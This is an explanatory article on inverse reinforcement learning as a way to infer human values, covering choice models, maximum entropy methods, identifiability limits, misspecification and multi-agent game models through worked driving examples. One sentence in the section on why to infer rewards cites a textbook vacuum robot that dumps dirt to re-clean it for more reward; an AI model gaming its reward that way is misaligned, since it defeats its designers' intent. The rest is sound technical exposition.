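# Learning human values from the behaviour of several people and agents by inverse reinforcement learning

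## Rewards, behaviour and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a record of what an agent did. A reward function gives each state and action a number that represents how much the agent wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the inverse problem in 1998. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Researchers have since proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn what people value. The theory starts from a single decision-maker, but people differ, so inferring rewards from the behaviour of many people may produce many reward functions or one blend that matches nobody's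 values.

### One driver's decision problem

Suppose a woman drives home from work every evening. Her state at any moment might be the junction she has reached and the traffic she can see, and her actions are the turns she can make. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. If she turns onto the motorway, she will probably reach the next exit in four minutes, but there is a small chance that she will get stuck in a jam. Her policy gives the probability that she takes each action in each state. A reward function r(s, a) scores action a in state s, and might penalise time spent driving and reward a view of the river. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward of 10 that is three steps away counts for 10γ³, which is 7.29 if γ is 0.9.

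These pieces make up a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's objective as the expected return:

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

An optimal policy maximises this sum. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return the driver can expect if she takes action a in state s and continues from the state it leads to.

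In the inverse problem, an observer has to infer the reward r from the road map, the transition probabilities and some months of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as finding the reward that best explains the behaviour. This requires an assumption about how what people want relates to what they do. Strict optimality is a poor assumption, because the driver takes the motorway on some evenings and the river road on others, in what looks like the same traffic.

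### From choice frequencies to values

The usual link is the logit choice rule, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum running over every available action b.

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and in the limit of infinite β she always picks the best action. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the rule Boltzmann rationality and describes it as the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning and AI alignment.

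With two options, the rule is easy to invert. The odds of choosing A over B are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the value of A minus the value of B, so the gap is the logarithm of the odds divided by β. Suppose the driver takes the motorway on 73% of evenings. If β is 1, the motorway is worth ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, more to her than the river road. With a gap of 2 she would take it 88% of the time, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. If β is 2, the same 73% implies a gap of only about 0.5. Her choice frequencies determine the product of β and the gap, but not either one separately, which is one of several limits on what can be learned from one person's choices.

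As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, the rule also satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. People's choices do not always follow this axiom. If the driver gets a second motorway entrance, as good as the one she uses and leading to the same lanes, the rule raises the predicted chance that she takes the motorway to 84%, or 42% for each entrance, although nothing about the drive has changed. The inferred values therefore depend on what the modeller counts as an option.

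### Features

A separate number for every state is hopeless for a real road network. Most IRL methods assume instead that the reward is a weighted sum of measured features, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ lists the features and w their weights. Let the driver care about two things. The motorway takes 20 minutes and has no river; the river road takes 26 minutes, with 4 kilometres beside the water. If a minute is worth −0.5 to her and a riverside kilometre +0.5, the motorway scores −10 and the river road −11. That is a gap of 1, hence the 73%. (Discounting is left out for simplicity.)

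A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of each feature it collects. Over many evenings, hers are 21.62 minutes and 1.08 riverside kilometres per trip. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on the fact that, when the reward is linear, the value of a policy is w · μ, where w is the reward weights and μ is the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same value under any weights, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's μ does as well as the demonstrator without learning w.

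Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates two steps. It finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the widest margin is no greater than a set tolerance. They tested it in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that avoided collisions above all else and one that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced all five styles, and the weight on collisions was −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the destructive one. These signs are sensible, but the theory does not guarantee them, since Abbeel and Ng state that the method guarantees performance and need not recover the underlying reward.

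### Maximum entropy IRL

Many different policies can collect the same feature totals, so matching alone does not pick one out. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a tie-breaker. Among all probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated totals, take the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preference between paths beyond what the matching requires. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

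P(path) = exp(w · φ(path)) / Z(w),

where φ(path) is the path's total of each feature and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ) over all possible paths. It is the logit choice rule with whole paths as the options. β has disappeared into the weights, since doubling β and doubling w have the same effect.

Finding w then means choosing the weights that make the recorded paths as probable as possible, which is a maximum-likelihood fit. The logarithm of a path's probability is w · φ(path) − ln Z(w), and the gradient of ln Z(w) is the average of φ that the model predicts. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore the demonstrated feature totals minus the predicted ones. At the best fit this gradient is zero, so the two are equal. Fitting by likelihood and matching feature expectations are the same procedure when the reward is linear. Gleave and Toyer prove this for the general case with discounting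 and uncertain outcomes.

The procedure can match the driver's behaviour and still recover the wrong weights. With both weights at zero, the model predicts an even split between the roads, which averages 23 minutes and 2 riverside kilometres a trip. She actually averages 21.62 minutes and 1.08 kilometres. Both averages are below the predictions, so the procedure lowers both weights until the model predicts that she takes the motorway 73% of the time. The weights are then about −0.115 per minute and −0.077 per riverside kilometre. The predicted averages now match hers exactly, but the weight on riverside kilometres is negative even though she likes the river. Two routes give only one equation for the two unknown weights, and the procedure found a different solution from the true one.

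Treating whole paths as the options, rather than single turns, also changes the predictions. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths between two points, two of which begin with the same turn. Suppose one applies the logit rule at each turn and values each turn by the best route that follows it. The solitary path then gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. Under maximum entropy every path gets a third. The later version of the method, maximum causal entropy IRL, goes back to choices at each turn and gets the thirds by redefining value:

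V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(next state)].

A junction with two equally good ways onward is now worth ln 2 more than a junction with one, which raises the probability of the shared first turn to two thirds. The demonstrator in effect receives a bonus for randomising. This bonus is a modelling convenience, but it is useful for human data because it gives every recorded path a positive probability, so an occasional bad turn does not rule out the true reward.

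The causal version also corrects how the 2008 model treats luck. The 2008 model can assign a high probability to a high-return path even when that path depends on a lucky outcome, so in uncertain environments it predicts that the agent will seek out risk. Maximum causal entropy conditions each action only on what the agent could have known at the time. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) defends the original model by deriving it another way, as the distribution over paths that stays closest to the environment's own dynamics while matching the features. It also reports that published implementations had computed the model's gradients only approximately, and that computing them exactly produces better learned rewards. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the causal principle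 to populations so large that each agent responds only to the overall distribution of the others.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 100,000 miles of GPS traces from taxis in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described each path by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips not used for fitting, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4% when they predicted the fastest route. The learned preferences clearly helped, but the test measured only prediction, and the example of the driver by the river shows that a reward can predict well and still be wrong about what someone likes.

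### Why infer a reward at all

Arora and Doshi recount that Russell proposed IRL in 1998 partly as a way to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described both this use and apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from a demonstrator.

The case for value alignment extends the idea of apprenticeship from skills to aims. Designers are bad at writing rewards. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its optimal policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. People who can do a task well may still be unable to specify its reward. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but doubted that they could write down the weights for driving well. If people can act on their values but cannot state them as numbers, their behaviour is an obvious source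 of evidence about those values, and Russell later suggested that machines might learn human values by observing people. This suggestion assumes that a reward function can represent what a person values, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute.

A system could also copy the behaviour without learning a reward. Behavioural cloning does this by fitting a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. It is weak in states the demonstrator has not visited. Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with a simple copier on a 128 by 128 grid where 30% of attempted moves failed. The copier repeated the demonstrator's action in any state where it had a recorded example and moved at random elsewhere. IRL had only 64 weights to learn and came close to the demonstrator's performance with far fewer recorded trajectories than the copier.

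The larger advantage is supposed to be transfer. Abbeel and Ng appeal to reinforcement learning's presupposition that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the motorway closes, a planner with the driver's reward can work out a new route, while a table of her usual turns is little use. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a worked example in which a cloned policy behaves more or less meaninglessly in a new environment, and notes that such a policy may break any constraints that environment imposes.

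However, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations from one fixed environment leave part of the reward undetermined, and the learned reward transfers only to environments whose dynamics are similar enough in the relevant respects. The driver's fitted weights fail in this way. Suppose the city opens a riverside road that takes 20 minutes and runs along the water for 4 kilometres. Under her true weights, she would choose it over the motorway 88% of the time, but the fitted weights predict 42%.

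Rewards are also useful for weighing one person's loss against another's gain, which matters more once several people are involved. A system needs some measure of how much each outcome matters to each person, and a copied policy contains no such measure. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, warns that behavioural cloning recovers no reward and is unfit for welfare analysis.

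### Three situations with several people or agents

"Learning from several agents" can mean three things. In the simplest case, people act separately, each with their own decision problem. Ziebart and colleagues treated taxi drivers this way, ignoring any effect of one cab on another. The observer must then decide whether to fit one reward or several.

When agents respond to each other, the observer needs a model of how they anticipate one another. Arora and Doshi describe a car trying to merge onto a busy motorway in front of or behind another. Whether the second driver should brake depends on what the merging driver is about to do, and the merging driver's best move depends on whether the second driver will brake. Each driver's environment therefore includes the other's policy, and Markov games can model this interaction.

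In the third case, the system serves several principals, meaning people on whose behalf it acts, who may want different things from a single decision. These conflicts would remain even if the system knew each person's reward perfectly. The problem is more complicated if the principals know that the system is learning from them and adjust their behaviour. All three cases can occur together, as when a city's traffic controller learns from commuters who get in each other's way and then sets the lights for all of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the abstract of a $100,000 grant to Stefano Ermon of Stanford University, states that with several agents, whoever designs the reward has to balance individual gain against overall social utility.

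These cases involve three kinds of reward function. An individual reward describes one person or agent. A pooled reward is a single function fitted to the behaviour of many people as if they were one. For example, Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to the behaviour of 25 taxi drivers and called it a "collective utility function". A socially combined reward is calculated from individual rewards using a social welfare function, such as their sum or minimum.

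A pooled reward can differ from every individual's reward and from their average, so it should not be mistaken for a social compromise. Suppose the 73% came from two commuters who had each made the same number of trips, one taking the motorway 96% of the time and the other 50%. With β at 1 for both, the first commuter's gap is ln(0.96/0.04), or 3.18, and the second's is 0. The pooled gap is about 1, while the average of their individual gaps is 1.59.

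Combining the two commuters' rewards into one social reward requires choosing a rule and a common scale. If the river road is set to zero for both commuters, the sum favours the motorway by 3.18, while the minimum, which counts only the worse-off person, leaves the two roads tied. The 3.18 also depends on β. If the first commuter is simply a more consistent chooser, with a β of 3, her gap shrinks to 1.06 and she has less influence on the decision.

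## What one person's choices reveal about a reward

The driver's 73% determines only the product of β and the reward gap between the two roads, so the gap could be positive or negative. A gap of 1 with a β of 1 fits her choices, but a gap of −1 with a β of −1 fits them equally well, and would mean that she prefers the river road and tends to pick whichever road she likes less. Recording more of her trips would not show which explanation is right.

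Almost everyone would reject the account with the negative β, but they would do so because of what they already believe about people. Her trips contain no evidence for or against the account. Milder versions are harder to dismiss, because people do procrastinate, follow habits and misjudge risks. An observer who assumes that people mostly choose what they want will record some of their mistakes as desires.

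### Wants and errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward R and a planner p that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy p(R). Every reward fits the behaviour under some planner, because a planner could produce the observed policy whatever the reward.

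Impossibility results like this are common. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that the usual remedy, preferring simple explanations, fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They then build three absurd explanations directly from the policy. For a driver, these would be that she wants nothing and just happens to drive this way, that she wants only to make exactly the turns she makes, and that she hates those turns and always does what she hates most. Each adds only a few lines of code to the policy.

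A sensible explanation has to contain much more, because a full account of someone's wants and errors would have to specify the strength of their biases in every situation. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even a sensible pair (p, R) has a mirror image, in which both the reward and the planner's use of it change sign, as with the driver whose β is −1. The mirror image produces the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple.

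The weak point of the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Each absurd explanation includes a program for the person's policy. If the shortest such program works by computing what the person wants and how they pursue it, then each absurd explanation contains the sensible one and is slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that biases are intricate, cultures disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple way to extract preferences from behaviour. This is good evidence that the sensible explanation is complicated, but much weaker evidence that it is more complicated than the behaviour. Similar reasoning would also count against physics, since one could always treat the whole history of the universe as its initial condition, leaving nothing for the laws to explain.

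A reasonable defence is that a sensible explanation also determines which of the person's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are. The explanation must then be longer than the policy, unless a short calculation can extract this information from the policy, and nobody has found one. The mirror-image explanation remains possible either way, because it differs from the sensible one by a few symbols, and which of the two is shorter may depend on the programming language.

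Asking people helps, but does not remove the problem. If the driver says she wishes she had taken the river road, the observer still has to decide whether she is sincere and whether she knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They do not think this makes inference hopeless, since people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. But IRL must assume that β is positive, because no amount of behaviour can confirm it.

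Calling a choice an error also presumes that the observer saw everything the person saw. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with the branch of econometrics that estimates preferences from sequences of decisions. Economists in that field derive the same logit formula without assuming any mistakes. In their model, the decision-maker always picks the best option, but the observer cannot see everything that makes it best. Perhaps the driver listens to the traffic report and takes the river road whenever the motorway is blocked. The two readings fit the data equally well but lead to opposite advice. Sending her down the motorway every evening helps her if her river trips are mistakes, but makes her worse off on 27% of evenings if they are responses to the radio.

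Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical version in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors prescribe treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were wrong. Their method first fits one shared reward, then finds the smallest adjustments to individual cases that would make the recorded decisions look near-optimal. The size of the adjustments indicates how much information could be missing. This works only because they choose to trust the doctors, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

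### Potential shaping

Suppose the observer knows β and has the right model of choice. The reward is still ambiguous once decisions have later consequences. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the third adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂). Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next step, so over an endless path only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount. The gaps between actions stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities. This transformation is known as potential shaping.

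One example has two states, with γ = 0.9, Φ(s₁) = 0 and Φ(s₂) = 5, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving from s₁ to s₂ adds a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Staying in s₂ then subtracts 0.5 per step, and moving back subtracts 5. If someone moves to s₂ and stays there forever, the discounted deductions total 4.5, which cancels the bonus. If they move back at the next step, the discounted deduction is 5 × 0.9, which is also 4.5.

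Suppose the environment changes so that "move" leaves a person in s₁. A system that stored the bonus with the action still adds 4.5 each time, without the penalties in s₂ that used to cancel it. Repeating this useless action forever is therefore worth 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45. A system that stored the bonus as a formula involving the next state would calculate a bonus of zero. The demonstrations could not show whether the reward was for taking the action or for arriving in s₂, because "move" always led from s₁ to s₂ in the original environment.

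Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full extent of this ambiguity for maximum causal entropy behaviour. In the notation used here, the rewards that produce a given policy π are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where V, the value of each state, can be any function at all. A count of unknowns shows why. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward consists of |S| × |A| numbers. The policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one for each state.

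### Watching in a second environment

Observing a person's choices in the altered environment that exposes the bad reward can also correct it. There, "stay" and "move" both keep the person in s₁, so the choice depends only on the actions' immediate rewards. A person who does not care about the actions themselves will choose each half the time. Under the reward with the 4.5 bonus and β at 1, they would choose "move" 99% of the time, so a few observations are enough to reject that reward.

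Cao and colleagues proved that two environments, or two discount factors, generally determine the reward up to an added constant if they differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether they do. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. The test places I − γ₁T¹ₐ beside I − γ₂T²ₐ for each action and stacks the resulting blocks into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that it has 2|S| − 1 linearly independent columns.

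The matrix has 2|S| columns because each of the two unknown value functions has |S| values. The two policies give linear equations that link these values. The rank can be at most 2|S| − 1, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. In the two-state example the matrix is 4 by 4 and has rank 3, so the altered environment differs enough from the original to determine the reward up to an added constant. Observing the original environment twice would give a rank of only 2.

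The rank test can mislead when transition probabilities are estimated from data, because rank is very sensitive to small changes. Two environments that barely differ can pass the test in theory and still magnify every error in the estimated policies. Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments is enough if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, as the weather does. The driver's choices therefore cannot show how much she enjoys sunshine itself, though they might show whether she prefers the river road in sunshine.

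Demonstrations in new environments can be hard to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one expected to add the most information. In its experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. However, varying the environment doesn't help distinguish what a person wants from the mistakes they make. Someone trying to maximise a reward would behave the same in every environment as someone trying to minimise its negative.

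The "multiple experts" in the title of Rolland and colleagues' paper all share one reward. They differ only in their surroundings or in how much they discount the future, so the result concerns several views of one set of preferences. It does not show how to learn the preferences of several people, and using it that way can go wrong without any warning. Suppose one person acts in the original two-state environment and another in the altered one. The first is indifferent to everything and acts at random. The second gets 0.9 from choosing "move" in s₁ and cares about nothing else. The equations have a solution: 0.9 for "move" in s₁, −0.1 for "stay" in s₂ and −1 for "move" in s₂. This reward reproduces both people's behaviour perfectly, and the environments pass the rank test. Yet it penalises everything that happens in s₂, where neither person has any reward or penalty at all. With more actions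 there would be more equations, and a conflict between two people would more often leave no solution, which would at least reveal the problem. (In games, changing a person's partners can play a similar role to changing the environment.)

### When the model of choice is wrong

These guarantees also require the observer to have the right model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far a person can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Under their weaker standard, the inferred reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one. The logit model meets this standard as long as the person chooses the best actions most often in every state, whatever the exact frequencies. Under their stronger standard, the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. The logit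 model meets this standard only if the person also follows a logit model, though the assumed β can be wrong as long as both it and the true value are positive. A wrong β only rescales the reward, which is harmless for one person but matters when a system adds up the rewards of several. The assumption that people act optimally tolerates no departure under either standard.

A person with a stubborn bad habit violates the assumption that people choose the best action most often. The maximum causal entropy model violates it too. In the earlier example of three equally good paths, two of which began with the same turn, that model gave the shared turn a probability of two thirds. An observer who applied the logit rule to the values of the best routes would conclude that the shared turn was better by ln 2, or about 0.7. Two of the most common models therefore lead to different inferred rewards from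 the same behaviour.

Skalse and Abate also proved that the guarantees fail if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong, though they expected small mistakes to do little harm. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that an arbitrarily small mistake in either can leave an error of about 0.5, which they consider very large. The error is the distance between two rewards, on a scale where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

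Potential shaping explains why a small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the person discounts at 0.91 and the observer assumes 0.9. In the observer's model, adding a shaping term calculated with 0.9 never changes which behaviour is optimal, so the inferred reward could include one with Φ(s₁) = 0 and Φ(s₂) = 500. At 0.9, this term adds nothing in total when the person moves from s₁ to s₂ and stays there. At 0.91, it adds 500 × (0.90 − 0.91)/(1 − 0.91), or about −56, so the inferred reward wrongly implies a strong aversion to s₂. The demonstrations don't limit Φ, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

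A third result is that a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking of the roads. If the driver takes the motorway on 50.1% of evenings, the inferred gap slightly favours the motorway, and at 49.9% it slightly favours the river road. If her β is 1, she loses little by taking either road. If it is 0.001, the same 50.1% implies a gap of 4, which means she cares a great deal about which road she takes but chooses erratically.

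These theorems describe worst cases. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would not pick a potential of 500. Skalse and Abate also accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the failures, provided that the restricted set includes the true reward. Even so, a failure may go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the reward fitted under a wrong model of behaviour is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

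*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) examines one such mistake in a driving task with cones, parked cars and patches of ice. It applies IRL that assumes unlimited attention to decision-makers with limited attention, and lets the model add a bonus for visiting ice. A driver who didn't notice the ice can then look like one who enjoys it. False beliefs cause a similar problem. A driver may take the river road because she wrongly thinks the motorway is closed, and according to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), behaviour only partly identifies an agent's model of the world. Some methods try to learn people's errors along with their rewards, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the ones it surveys assume a fixed policy, which poorly describes someone still learning their way around a new city.

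### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards without specifying how people make mistakes. For each demonstrator, the analyst states a bound ε on how far that person's return falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators' bounds hold. These rewards form a feasible reward set, an idea that also extends to games.

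The two commuters take the motorway on 96% and 50% of days. Kim and colleagues give ε a fixed meaning by scaling rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, so if the motorway is worth m, the river road is worth 1 − m. If the first commuter loses at most 0.01, m must lie between about 0.495 and 0.625. If the second loses at most 0.1, m must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Both conditions hold only when m is between about 0.495 and 0.6. The second commuter, who chooses at random, lowers the upper limit from 0.625 to 0.6 because, with a larger m, choosing at random would lose more than 0.1.

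Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set if the earlier bounds stay the same. Kim and colleagues also prove that a group of demonstrators can recover the rewards that make the ideal policy optimal even if none of them comes close to that policy. This requires their mistakes to be varied enough to rule out every seriously wrong reward, and the declared bounds to be nearly exact. In some of the cases they construct, maximum entropy IRL keeps a fixed error even when each demonstrator has their own β, while the feasible set approaches the right answer. However, a constant reward always remains in the set because it makes every policy optimal, so the method needs a further rule for choosing a useful reward.

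The bounds are normative assumptions expressed as numbers, and the demonstrators must again share one reward. Suppose the second commuter instead takes the motorway on 4% of days. The first commuter's true m is 0.6 and the second's is 0.4. Each loses less than 0.01 by their own standards, so both declared bounds of 0.01 are correct. The values of m that satisfy both bounds run from about 0.495 to 0.505. This range excludes both true values and makes the commuters appear to hardly care which road they take, although their preferences are opposite.

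## How interacting agents are assumed to choose

When drivers respond to each other, as at the motorway merge, an observer can infer what they want only by assuming something about what they expect each other to do.

### Markov games

The usual model of such situations is a Markov game. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) define one in *MA-UITD* by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, transition probabilities and a discount factor. All the agents act at once, and their joint action determines the probability of each next state. Each agent i has its own reward function, rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of the other agents. With only one agent, a Markov game is a Markov decision process.

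Suppose the driver and another car reach a junction together. She gets 2 for going if the other car yields, −10 if it also goes, and 0 for yielding. The other car goes 30% of the time, so going is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−10), or −1.6, and with β at 1 she goes 17% of the time. An observer who ignores the other car concludes that she prefers waiting. This observer also predicts that she will go 17% of the time at a junction where the other car always yields, but going there is worth 2, so she goes 88% of the time.

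If the other driver never changes his policy, the game is an ordinary decision problem for her, and single-agent IRL works as well as it usually does. But the reward it finds is an average over his actions, so it changes when his policy changes. A city therefore can't use that reward to predict how she would respond to a new priority rule.

Knowing that the other car goes 30% of the time helps, but is not enough to determine her rewards. Let x be the reward for a clear crossing and y the reward for a collision. She goes 17% of the time, which implies only that 0.7x + 0.3y = −1.6. The true values fit, but so do x = −4 and y = 4, which would describe someone who goes in the hope of crashing. Observing her at a second junction, where other cars go 10% of the time, would determine both rewards. She goes there 69% of the time, so 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.8, and the only solution to both equations is x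 = 2 and y = −10. Changing the drivers she meets identifies her rewards here, as changing the environment did for a single person.

This calculation assumes that she knows how often other cars go at each junction. More generally, the value she acts on is

Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ μᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), with the sum running over the others' possible actions,

where μᵢ is her belief about what the others will do. Zhang and colleagues point out that equilibrium and limited reasoning amount to different restrictions on this belief. Models of joint behaviour also differ in how reliably they take people to act on what they believe.

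### Equilibrium models

In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the policies the others actually follow. This assumes that agents have correct beliefs about each other and make no errors. Finding the equilibria at the junction also requires a reward for the other driver. Suppose he gets 1 for a clear crossing, −10 for a collision and 0 for yielding. It is then an equilibrium for either driver to go while the other yields.

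There is also a third equilibrium, in which both randomise. A perfect optimiser randomises only between actions of equal value, so he must go 1/6 of the time to make her indifferent, and she must go 1/11 of the time to make him indifferent. This complicates IRL because how often she goes depends on his reward, not hers. If a clear crossing became worth 4 to her, she would still go 1/11 of the time, and he would go more often.

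*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, reports that a game in which merging drivers anticipate how motorway traffic will respond explained human merging better than fixed rules about gap size. However, according to the survey, small changes in reward weights can change the equilibrium from yielding to aggressive merging.

In a correlated equilibrium, agents coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light. A joint action is drawn at random, each agent is instructed to play its own part, and no agent can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Agents are assumed to make no errors and to know how their own instruction relates to what the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents' instructions are statistically independent.

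Suppose the light gives each driver a turn half the time. Obeying it is best for both, since a driver gets a payoff of 2 for going on green and −10 for running a red light. An observer who cannot see the light and treats the two drivers' choices as independent would think that a driver who goes accepts a 50% risk of collision. If she were indifferent between going and yielding at that risk, a clear crossing would have to be worth 10 to her. The observer could find the mistake by looking at both drivers' choices together, because the two cars never go at the same time.

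Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, keeps the correct beliefs but allows errors. Every agent follows the logit choice rule given how the others actually behave:

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = exp(βᵢ Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ)) / Σ exp(βᵢ Q̄ᵢ(s, b)), with μᵢ equal to the others' true policies.

The equation has to hold for all the agents at once. At the junction, it holds when he goes 30% of the time and she goes 17% of the time. If she goes 17% of the time, going is worth about −0.85 to him, so with β at 1 he goes 30% of the time. He gains less than she does from a clear crossing but goes more often, because she is less likely to be in his way. As β rises, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria. A related concept, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, lets the agents' actions be correlated.

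The choice between Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium (QRE) changes the inferred reward. Suppose the observer knows that a collision is worth −10 to a driver and that the other car goes 30% of the time. If she goes 17% of the time, QRE implies that a clear crossing is worth 2 to her. Under Nash equilibrium, she randomises only if she is indifferent between going and waiting, so the value x of a clear crossing must satisfy 0.7x = 3, which makes x about 4.3.

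### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models drop the assumption that agents have correct beliefs about each other. A level-0 agent does not think about the others and might choose at random. A level-1 agent assumes everyone else is level-0 and responds accordingly, a level-2 agent assumes everyone else is level-1, and so on. In the original version, agents choose the best response to these assumed opponents, while in the quantal version they follow the logit rule.

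If level-0 drivers go half the time, going is worth −4 to our driver at level 1, so she goes 2% of the time. At level 2 she expects the other driver to go just as rarely, so she goes 87% of the time. At level 3 she expects him to go most of the time, so she almost never goes. Adding more levels never brings her to the quantal response equilibrium, where she would go 17% of the time.

The cognitive hierarchy model is less extreme. As *General Social Agents* (2025) describes it, each level responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, and an average level of 1.5 often predicts human behaviour well. If the average is 1.5 and drivers make logit errors, a level-2 driver expects 40% of the others to be level 0 and 60% to be level 1, and goes 38% of the time.

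All these predictions depend on what level-0 drivers do, a point that *ElementaryNet* (2025) stresses. If they always yielded, a level-1 driver would go 88% of the time instead of 2%.

For each model, the table gives the reward for a clear crossing that an observer would infer from the driver's 17%. The reward for a collision is fixed at −10 except in the first row, where the observer ignores the other car.

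| Assumed model | Her assumed belief that the other car goes | Inferred reward for a clear crossing |
|---|---|---|
| No other car | None | −1.6 |
| Nash equilibrium | 30% | 4.3 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 30% | 2 |
| Level 1 | 50% | 6.8 |
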